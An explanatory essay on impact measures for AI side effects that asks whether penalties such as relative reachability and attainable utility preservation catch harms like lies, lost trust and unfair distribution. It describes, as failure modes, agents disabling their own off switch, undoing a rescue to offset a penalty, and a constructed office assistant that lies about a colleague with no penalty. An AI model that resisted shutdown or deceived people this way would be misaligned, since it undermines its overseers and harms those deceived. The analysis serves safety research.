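# Whether impact measures can capture harms that leave no physical trace

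## What impact measures compute and where a harm can escape them

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI system's actions change its surroundings. Designers usually subtract this number from the system's reward, the score the system learns to maximise, so that the less disruptive of two ways to do a job scores higher. The idea comes from research on side effects, which are changes a system causes that its stated objective neither requires nor forbids. Researchers have mostly worked with physical examples, above all a broken vase. An AI system can also cause harm without physically damaging anything, for example by leaving people with false beliefs, exposing private facts, ruining a reputation, treating one group worse than another or altering what people want. Whether an impact measure detects these harms depends on what it is calculated from.

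*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the vase example to the field. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its direct path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward contains no term for vases. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

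Penalising change in general avoids having to list every harm. Amodei and colleagues expected this to work because people have already arranged their surroundings mostly as they like them, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than help. They also noted that side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting, so one penalty might serve for many jobs. This reasoning is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the penalty will capture any particular harm.

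### The penalty and its parts

Most proposals fit a general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote down:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time step t, which consists of the values of all the variables that the system or its evaluator uses to describe the world. R_spec is the reward that the designer specified. The baseline bₜ is the state with which sₜ is compared. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that number counts against R_spec.

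The multiplier λ also converts units, since the reward may count boxes while d counts something else. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrated its role with two irreversible acts, breaking a vase and breaking an egg. An agent can avoid the vase by taking a few extra steps, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty is large enough to make the agent walk around the vase but small enough that it still makes the omelette. Such a λ can be hard to find, because, as Lindner and colleagues pointed out, a designer who starts high and lowers λ in fixed steps may go from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and derives guarantees on how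 often violations occur.

For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues gave a template that covers the two best-known proposals:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is a "source of value", Vₓ is how good a state is according to that source, wₓ is its weight, and f summarises the difference, for instance by taking its absolute value. The sources are the states the agent can still reach in relative reachability, and other goals the agent could pursue in attainable utility preservation (AUP).

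### What counts as "no change"

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the room as it was when the robot began. This works when only the agent changes things. When other people do too, the penalty also covers their changes, so the agent can lower its penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats whatever reaches the end. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish, but under a starting-state penalty it took the dish off the belt.

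An inaction baseline, the state the world would have reached by time t had the agent done nothing since the start, removes that incentive. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. But the inaction baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is on the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a deviation, and the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

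A stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual world with the one that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing for that step. The measure penalizes the agent once for each effect, when it acts, and undoing the effect later does not cancel the penalty. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. Designers address this by simulating both states forward with the agent idle and comparing the two futures. This catches only the delayed effects that the simulation's model of the world can predict.

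Doing nothing is not always safe, either. Lindner and colleagues observed that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Inaction remains a common baseline, however, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the approach as penalising deviations from a baseline in which the agent often takes no action.

### What "no physical trace" means

Every harm leaves a physical trace in the literal sense. A libel consists of ink or stored bits, and a false belief is a state of someone's brain. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that everything an AI does or refrains from doing rearranges particles, and that the differences compound with time. A physical difference is therefore necessary for an impact but far from sufficient. In their example, it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have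 been. "Harm without a physical trace" is shorthand for harm that damages no object. The practical question is whether any variable in the state takes a different value when the harm occurs.

Armstrong and Levinstein made the dependence on variables explicit. In one of their proposals they sort possible worlds into cells according to the values of chosen variables, and treat any two worlds in the same cell as equivalent. Their sample variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Now take two outcomes, u and v, which differ in that an assistant program told somebody a lie in u and told the truth in v. Write φ(u) and φ(v) for their descriptions in the chosen variables. If φ(u) = φ(v), then for every deviation measure d and every baseline b on that description,

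d(φ(u), b) = d(φ(v), b),

because a function returns one output for one input. Multiplying both sides by λ changes nothing. It makes no difference whether d counts reachable states, compares attainable goals or comes out of a neural network: if it works from φ alone, the lie and the truth cost the same. The economist Amartya Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, made the corresponding point about ethics. Any principle of choice uses some kinds of information and rules out others, and one can judge a principle by what it rules out.

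Descriptions of the state that are equal at one moment may differ later. Suppose the lie was about a train time. The person who believed it arrives late, and the state includes arrival times. Under an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the penalty rises, because in the baseline the person was on time. Under the stepwise baseline it does not, because by then the person is late whether or not the agent acts at the last step. A forward simulation could have penalized the agent when it lied, but only if its model included the person's beliefs.

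Armstrong and Levinstein's answer was to use millions or even billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that a powerful AI could not do anything large without disturbing some of them. That is a reasonable defence against sweeping change, which was their concern, but a lie to one person does not affect a variable like the air pressure in Dhaka. A designer can't describe everything either. Lindner and colleagues warned that in a chaotic environment any ordinary action leads to a state far from the baseline, so a penalty strong enough to matter keeps the agent from acting at all. Amodei and colleagues had already remarked that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. Somebody has to choose the variables, and a harm that does not change them adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

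### Four ways a harm can escape

A harm can escape an impact measure in four ways. It can be missing from the state, or be in the state but carry little or no weight. It can disappear when the measure adds up effects across people. It can also lie in the history of what happened, while the resulting state is the same as it would have been anyway.

An assistant program could get its user a table at a full restaurant by falsely telling the manager that the user has just recovered from cancer. The calendar, booking and bill would look the same as after a lucky cancellation. No variable would record what the manager now believes, so the lie would be missing from the state. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, defines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and its goal did not explicitly prescribe.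 This definition is deliberately wider than "any change in the model", and one danger the paper lists is that a model may lack the vocabulary to represent some side effect. A person who foresees the harm then has no direct way to make avoiding it part of the goal. Such gaps are normal, because engineers choose variables for the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) notes that what an agent can observe depends on its state representation and its sensors. An agent has no sensor for beliefs. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, criticises the main penalty methods for assuming a fully observable environment, which hardly exists outside board games. Klassen and colleagues saw some hope in general-purpose models that learn very large vocabularies from data, since these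 might contain variables for effects that the person who set the goal never considered.

An impact measure can have a variable for a harm and still count the harm incorrectly. Suppose an editing program deletes the word "not" from a four-hundred-word job reference. A measure that counts changed words would rate this as a smaller impact than correcting two typing errors, although the deletion may lose the applicant the job. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point with a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable.

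Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Some reactions give off harmless products such as oxygen, and others give off poisons. The system chooses a reaction with high output and little waste by mass, but that waste may be mostly toxic. Adjusting λ does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of poison in place. The penalty needs a separate weight for toxicity. The template can include one, in wₓ and Vₓ, but the designer then has to specify what matters, which a penalty on change was meant to make unnecessary.

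Penalising a harm directly can work reasonably well when designers know about it in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents grant one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty is not a general impact measure, because the experimenters had identified the harm before they penalised it.

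Adding up benefits across people also loses information about how they are divided. In the classic illustration, two people share a cake of ten slices, each counted as one unit of benefit. Divisions of five and five and of nine and one both sum to ten. Sen (1979) objected in *Equality of What?* that under a rule that maximises the sum of utility, the smallest gain in that sum outweighs the most blatant inequality. A single number can reflect distribution if it is not a plain sum. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, listed other ways to combine benefits into one number, and these distinguish the two divisions. The minimum is five for the even division and one for the uneven one, and the products are 25 and nine.

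The template for d contains such a sum. If each x stands for one person, the weights are equal and f is the absolute value, then six people who each lose one unit produce the same penalty as one person who loses six. Squaring the losses would distinguish the two cases, with totals of six and 36, but it would not show who bears the loss. The penalty would be the same whichever person lost the six units, even if the people who lose always come from one ethnic group. Sen argued that non-discrimination requires information that measures of well-being do not fully capture. A woman who earns less than the men in the same job has a complaint because she does the same work, whether or not she is worse off overall.

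Finally, the harm may lie in how a state came about. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of 24 doughnuts shared among three children, who eat each doughnut as soon as they get it. Afterwards the room contains three children and no doughnuts, whether each child ate eight or one child ate them all. Judging whether the sharing was fair requires a record of who received what. In a more serious example, two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine. One plan sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first B spends two months without any, and early doses may prevent illness.

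Timing and repetition can matter even for minor nuisances. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues considered a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians. Its user may tolerate this occasionally but object if it happens all the time, yet the car's state may not include a count of past splashes. The general formula also penalizes each step separately, but the severity of the whole trip may not equal a sum of single-step penalties.

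In principle, a lost history is one more missing variable, because a designer can put a record of the past into the state. A tally of doughnuts per child, for example, makes it possible to assess the sharing again. In practice, a missing history is harder to fix, because a new sensor can detect a present fact but can't recover a past one that nobody arranged to record. Keeping a perfect memory also makes the state grow without bound as the task goes on, according to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025). *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) warns that an enlarged state may bring new risks and require extensive data collection. Srivastava and colleagues left the car's state unchanged and trained a small separate controller to classify whole trips by severity. It learned from trips that someone, typically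 a human, had already graded, so it could catch only the kinds of harm that the graders had noticed.

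## Relative reachability: counting the states that can still be reached

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would cover harms nobody had listed in advance. They proposed comparing the future in which a signal passes along a wire and switches the AI on (X) with the future in which the signal fails and the AI stays off (¬X). They described several ways to compare them, some of which would capture more of social life than others.

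### The world with and without the AI

One version tracks a long list of coarse features of the world. Besides the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, the sample list includes the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Only the stock exchange is social, since its closing numbers depend on what people believe and want. For each combination V of values, the penalty takes the difference between the probability of V with the AI on and with it off, and keeps the largest:

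max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

A false report that predictably moved the Shanghai market would raise this number, but one about a neighbour would not. A designer could add more social variables, such as divorce rates or the number of libel suits, but a harm to one person would still tend to be too small to notice in them. Armstrong and Levinstein relied on the same effect. They ruled out the AI's own electricity consumption as a variable because it depends too directly on X, but allowed a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is lost in the noise.

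Comparing probabilities also leaves out effects that nobody could have predicted. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They count this as low impact because many minor effects could have swung such an election. That seems right for a choice of breakfast, but if the AI had told the voter a lie and couldn't have foreseen which candidate it would favour, the lie's effect on the election would count for just as little.

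Another version measures how important it is to know whether the AI was on. It uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores whole futures by a different standard. The penalty is the largest change in expected score between X and ¬X for any function in the set. Ideally the set would cover nearly everything that people care about. Because the penalty is a maximum, not an average, a single function that scored futures by one person's reputation could trigger it. This version therefore has the best chance of covering harms without a physical trace, if somebody supplies the right functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, might select them.

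Another proposal measures impact by detectability. If no record remains of somebody who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. In the formal version, an ideal observer receives random pieces of data about a later time, perhaps fifty years on, until the data are more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis (AI on or AI off) as under the other. The less data the observer needs, the greater the AI's impact.

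This test would probably detect a rumour that spread widely, because such a rumour leaves messages, articles and changed decisions behind. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that low impact might be impossible for a similar reason, because the fact that the AI had done something might get "reported, passed on, commented upon" and affect economic policy or philosophy. But if a rumour lost one clerk a promotion and everyone forgot it within a year, the observer would have almost nothing to find. The amount of evidence is also a poor guide to harm. A popular joke and a popular slander may be equally easy to detect, and the forgotten Londoner may have suffered badly from a neighbour's malice that left no record either.

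The most serious gap comes from a step Armstrong and Levinstein took to make the AI useful. A coherent message is strong evidence that the AI is on, so a strict penalty would keep it silent. They therefore proposed comparing the future in which the AI sends the message with one in which a random process happens to produce the same words. The message's effects occur in both futures, so they cancel out. They acknowledged that this does nothing to make the message itself safe. For a system that acts mainly by writing to people, the exemption covers lies, slanders and disclosures, because all of these do their damage through the message.

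### How relative reachability works

Armstrong and Levinstein did not run any of these comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues chose something that a small program can compute: which states the agent can still reach. Earlier researchers had used a simple version, which penalises the agent for making the baseline state unreachable. That penalty hits its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability looks at every state instead. It starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

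reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and reach(x, y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. The deviation measure is then

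d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(reach(bₜ, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

where S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. Taking the maximum with zero means that the measure counts losses and ignores gains. If nothing happens by chance and γ = 1, every reach is either 0 or 1, and d is simply the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small boards where the agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Neither push is strictly reversible, because even if the agent moves the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. On a scale where 0 means the box is in the corner and 1 means the agent took the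 better route, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents with the simple penalty under every baseline. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it right does.

In other tests, the score depended on the baseline. Relative reachability scored 0 on the sushi belt with a starting-state baseline, and its discounted version scored 0 on the vase belt with the ordinary inaction baseline because of offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well on both. Another test let the agent disable its own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when it was penalised only for losses in reachability, but left it alone when it was penalised for gains as well. Staying switched on keeps states within reach, so a penalty on losses gives the agent no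 reason to accept being turned off.

The tests were run under favourable conditions. The experimenters tried eight values of the penalty's multiplier for each variant and kept the one that scored best on a function encoding what the designer really wanted. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only on small boards. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that the need to observe the state makes existing impact measures hard to apply to advanced agents. The tests involved a box, a vase, a dish and a switch. The only person in them, the sushi customer, has no beliefs or opinions the agent could change.

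### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a reward. The agent earns extra reward for being able to carry out a possible next task in the same environment. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be chosen. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do tasks that need it, such as putting flowers in it. To keep the agent from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway, the method compares it with an imaginary agent that has been idle from the start. If the real agent needs n steps to finish a task and the idle one would need n′, the reward for that task is γ^max(n, n′). In a deterministic environment, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

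The more important change is to start the baseline at the beginning of the episode instead of at the previous step. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty with forward simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. A baseline that starts earlier still contains the intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The same applies to a false statement that the agent could correct before anyone relies on it. If the state included beliefs, a stepwise penalty would penalize the agent for the statement but give it no reason to make the correction.

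With exact calculation, the future-task agent caused no side effects and no interference in four gridworlds. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. In the simple box world, the approximation averaged 0.22, compared with one for the agent without the extra reward.

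### A vase and a colleague's trust

Both methods give every state equal weight, and a constructed example shows how this affects the penalty for a social harm. An office robot can break a vase, and it can lose a colleague's trust by lying to her. Assume that there is no discounting, that both losses are permanent, and that doing nothing would preserve both the vase and the trust. The vase is whole or broken and the trust is kept or lost, which makes four states, all reachable from the baseline. After breaking the vase, the robot can no longer reach the two states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. Losing the colleague's trust also makes two states unreachable, so it receives the same penalty.

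The penalties change when the designer describes the same office differently:

| Description of the office | States | Cost of breaking the vase | Cost of losing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and trust, both losses permanent | 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Trust left out | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Eight arrangements of shards, which the robot can rearrange | 18 | 2/18 | 9/18 |
| Eight arrangements of shards, each fixed for good | 18 | 16/18 | 9/18 |
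| Vase and trust, but trust can be regained | 4 | 2/4 | 0 |

Relative reachability penalizes the lie only when the state includes trust. The formula doesn't need to change, because it treats a variable that describes someone's opinion the same way as one that describes porcelain.

The size of the penalty depends on how the designer models the vase. Suppose the designer replaces "broken" with eight arrangements of the shards, perhaps because the robot has to sweep them up. The vase now has nine possible values and the office has 18 states. If the robot can turn any arrangement into any other, breaking the vase rules out only the two states in which it is whole. Losing trust rules out nine, so its penalty is four and a half times as large, although nothing about the lie has changed. If the shards stay exactly where they fall, breaking the vase rules out 16 states, and its penalty is nearly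 twice the penalty for losing trust.

In this example, the penalty for a first loss is the share of that variable's own values that the robot can no longer reach. If a designer takes the colleague's feelings seriously and divides "trust lost" into eight shades of distrust, between which the colleague can move freely, the penalty for losing her trust falls from 1/2 to 1/9. Splitting one "broken vase" state into eight is likewise a refinement of the world model. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes a measure of people's power to reach their goals, avoids treating single states as goals partly because a set of such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

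Reversibility matters just as much. If the colleague's trust can be regained, every state remains reachable and the penalty for losing it is 0. This holds even if the robot never apologises, because the calculation depends on what the robot could do. Discounting softens this result. With γ = 0.99 and a hundred steps needed to regain the trust, the penalty is about 0.32, compared with about 0.50 if the loss is permanent. But this penalty reflects how long the repair would take, and a lie can do great harm in an afternoon. Trivial changes can also be permanent. If the trust variable is replaced with one for whether the colleague has heard a certain joke, telling her the joke carries a penalty of 2/4, the same as breaking the vase, because she can't unhear it.

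The penalty also depends on the order of events. After the vase has broken, only two states can still be reached, and losing trust removes one of them. Under a stepwise baseline, the penalty for the same lie is then 1/4 instead of 2/4. Relative reachability can therefore register a social harm, but its formula has no term for how bad the harm is. The penalty depends instead on how finely the designer has divided each variable, whether the change is reversible and what has already gone wrong.

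### Weights and other ways of counting

Krakovna and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They noted that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggested giving each state a weight that the system could learn from human feedback. They also suggested calculating the measure over a set of representative states, which would reduce the effect of near-duplicates if somebody chose the set well. In the version with movable shards, counting each whole-vase state eight times as much as each broken-vase state brings both losses back to one half. Weights can also express importance. In the four-state version, counting the states with trust nine times as much as those without raises the penalty for losing trust to 18/20 and leaves the penalty for breaking the vase at 10/20. This repairs the example only because we already know that trust matters more than the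 vase. Lindner and colleagues say that how to specify the value of different side effects remains an open problem.

An alternative is to count variables instead of states. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, trained agents in skills that each change one chosen variable, and defined a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between its start and its end. By that measure, the broken vase and the lost trust each count as one, however many ways the shards could be arranged. In training, they penalized the change in each variable as a fraction of the largest change possible for it, so a variable that runs from 0 to 100 carries no more weight than one that runs from 0 to 1.

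They tested this in gridworlds where an agent could trample plants while gathering resources or track mud across the floor while fetching treasure. The reward for the later task did not account for this damage. Agents with the focused skills still avoided it, while agents with skills from the other methods caused it in pursuit of the reward. In a separate test with the mud, where the task required keeping the floor fairly clean, the agents failed without the penalty. One of the rival methods discouraged skills from having different effects on the other variables, and Colaço Carr and colleagues pointed out that a robot arm can satisfy this by knocking over the same cup of coffee every time.

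This is good evidence that an even weighting of variables can work, but it replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with an arbitrary choice of variables. If a designer records the colleague's trust in the robot's honesty, competence and discretion as three variables instead of one, losing all of that trust counts three times as much. The measure also uses the starting state as its baseline, so it can penalize the agent for changes that other people make. The experimenters supplied the variables by hand, and none of the variables described what anybody thought or felt.

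Learning could replace some of this manual work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites earlier work in which a system used the order of its observations to learn which actions are reversible. The paper adds that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes during evaluation rather than training. A system that learned this way might discover that trust is slow to return, but only if its observations indicate whether the colleague still trusts it.

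*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) counts what a person can achieve, whereas relative reachability counts what the agent can reach. If someone can choose with certainty among k goals, the paper defines that person's power as log₂ k bits. If the same logarithm is applied to the robot's states, order no longer matters, because losing trust removes one bit whether or not the vase has already broken. The result still depends on how finely the states are divided. With 18 states and movable shards, breaking the vase removes only 0.17 bits, while losing trust still removes one. Under the paper's neutrality rule, power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are, so a person's ability to keep a good name would count for no more than any other equally attainable goal.

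*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a side-effect penalty can depend heavily on whose options the system considers. Its gridworld recreates a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The penalty penalizes the agent when an action leaves it less able than doing nothing would to earn reward under randomly generated reward functions. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest path to the agent's goal. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get through and so freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes. When the penalty was added, the agent spared the vat and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

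The state already included the trapped person's position before Tong and colleagues added a second term, which applies the same random reward functions to that position and rewards the agent for improving it. With this term, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. The agent could estimate the position's value because it had climbed into vats during training and found that it could not get out. It is harder to see how an agent would learn from its own experience what a person loses when a colleague stops trusting them.

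## Attainable utility: measuring what agents can still achieve

Relative reachability counts the states an agent can no longer reach, whether or not anybody cares about them. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, came to think that researchers taking this approach were wrong to start by asking how much the world changes. In a series of illustrated essays in 2019, he asked instead why some changes feel like a big deal to people and others don't.

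### Why events matter to someone

In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) argued that impact depends on a person's values and situation. A traffic jam matters to a commuter who is late for work but not to anyone else. If the sun exploded, almost anyone on Earth would suffer, whatever their goals, but an alien near a distant star could be unaffected. Impact also depends on what people expected. Someone who had grown up expecting the explosion would be overwhelmed to learn that it wasn't coming, while the same news changes nothing for us.

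Turner answered in the next essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*, that an event matters to someone because it changes how well they can get what they want. "Attainable utility" is his term for how well a person could do, by their own standards, from their present position.

Turner went on to argue that the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would matter to no one. A person would feel much the same about receiving a $20,000 bonus even if they had no idea what anything was made of. Turner then gave himself three minutes to list events that matter a great deal but would score low on a measure of changed objects. His list included failing a critical exam, losing much of one's memory and having one's heart broken.

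The theory handles all of these by considering what a person can still achieve. A person with a broken heart wanted a life with somebody and can no longer have it. A person with a ruined reputation may have more trouble getting jobs, clients and friends. Nobody has to specify the physical changes in anyone's brain. The theory treats a broken vase the same way, so the damage matters only if somebody wanted the vase.

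Turner conceded that a description of the world must be rich enough to represent what people care about. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, one reader struggled to see how the claim was not a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but said it was useful because it drew attention to a point that earlier writing on impact had mostly omitted, that an AI system should leave people able to get what they want.

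Turner's theory counts a harm that leaves no physical trace only if it affects something the victim wants. Another reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces an address. The address determines what the driver does next, but he has no preference between destinations, so in Turner's sense it has no impact on him. By the same reasoning, a lie that sends someone home by a different but equally good route has no impact unless the person also wants not to be lied to.

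### The penalty

Turner had already developed a method with a similar name, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The theory concerns what people can achieve, but the method measures what the AI agent can achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which play no part in its task and serve only to calculate the penalty. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total reward of that kind it could collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

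PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by SCALE expresses the change as a share of everything the agent could achieve by staying idle. Taking the absolute value makes gains count as well as losses, so an agent that avoids being switched off incurs a penalty for the abilities it keeps.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked why the method uses the robot's abilities at all. A broken vase is bad for Filan because he can no longer put it on his table, whatever the robot might have wanted to do with it. Turner replied that the choice was largely for convenience, because designers know which actions a robot can take, but nobody knows how to write down everything a person can do. He also argued that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot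 and it can still do the right thing once corrected. This assumes that the robot's abilities are a fair proxy for theirs, which Turner admitted isn't always true. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. The proxy is reasonable for vases, because a robot that can still put flowers in a vase can do so for its owner. It is much weaker for a reputation, because a robot's ability to do things in an office doesn't show whether the people there respect a particular person.

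### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP on five small boards, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling the agent's own off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. The agent received one point for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters deducted two points, but the agent could not observe this penalty. By default, the experimenters used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state.

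The full version of AUP, which simulated nine steps ahead, achieved the best outcome on all five boards. An ordinary agent failed the first three. Relative reachability, in the configuration tested, failed the off-switch and vase boards. When the experimenters gave AUP a different baseline or penalised only losses, it failed in the same ways as relative reachability had in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used their baseline and absolute values. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable utility.

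A version that learned by trial and error, and compared only the next step, also failed with the off switch. Q is calculated as if the agent will do whatever best serves the auxiliary reward from the next step on, so if the agent can still disable the switch one step later, waiting loses almost none of that reward. With a single auxiliary reward for staying on and a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with a future in which the agent is off.

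Some boards include a human, represented as a moving object that disappears when the agent touches it. AUP can register the disappearance because the random rewards cover every state, including those with the human present. The boards do not represent anyone's beliefs or opinions of others.

Random rewards work, surprisingly, and about five were enough on the crate board. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. A destroyed robot can't pursue any goal, and damaged equipment gets in the way of many. Turner said in the AXRP interview that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the paper. The correlation is among the agent's own abilities, so it gives no reason to expect a person's reputation to rise and fall with them.

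In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, which did not depend on green cells. They measured side effects by how far the fragile green patterns differed at the end from what they would have become without the agent.

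The experimenters used one auxiliary reward because an agent could not have learned from a separate random number for each of billions of states. They collected 100,000 images from random exploration and trained a network to compress each image into a single number, which served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

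| SafeLife task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy version | higher | 27.8% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

A simple penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the tasks, but it earned less reward in all four. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty mostly wandered and usually earned nothing. These results are a substantial success for AUP in a large and chaotic world. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, which remains unexplained. An auxiliary reward made from a random combination of pixels, without the compression network,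 helped a good deal in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others.

The paper's opening examples of harm include recommendation systems radicalising their users, but in SafeLife the harm is always a disturbed pattern on a grid. Turner and colleagues also warned that an agent may have more distant effects "which are not reflected in its auxiliary action values".

### A rumour with no penalty

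A constructed example shows how such an effect can escape. An office assistant program has two auxiliary goals, keeping the shared calendar in order and filing invoices. It could achieve values of 0.9 and 0.7 on them if it did nothing now. To get a meeting room that a colleague has booked, it tells her manager, falsely, that she has been missing deadlines. Her chance of promotion falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The assistant can still manage the calendar and file invoices exactly as before, so

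PENALTY = |0.9 − 0.9| + |0.7 − 0.7| = 0.

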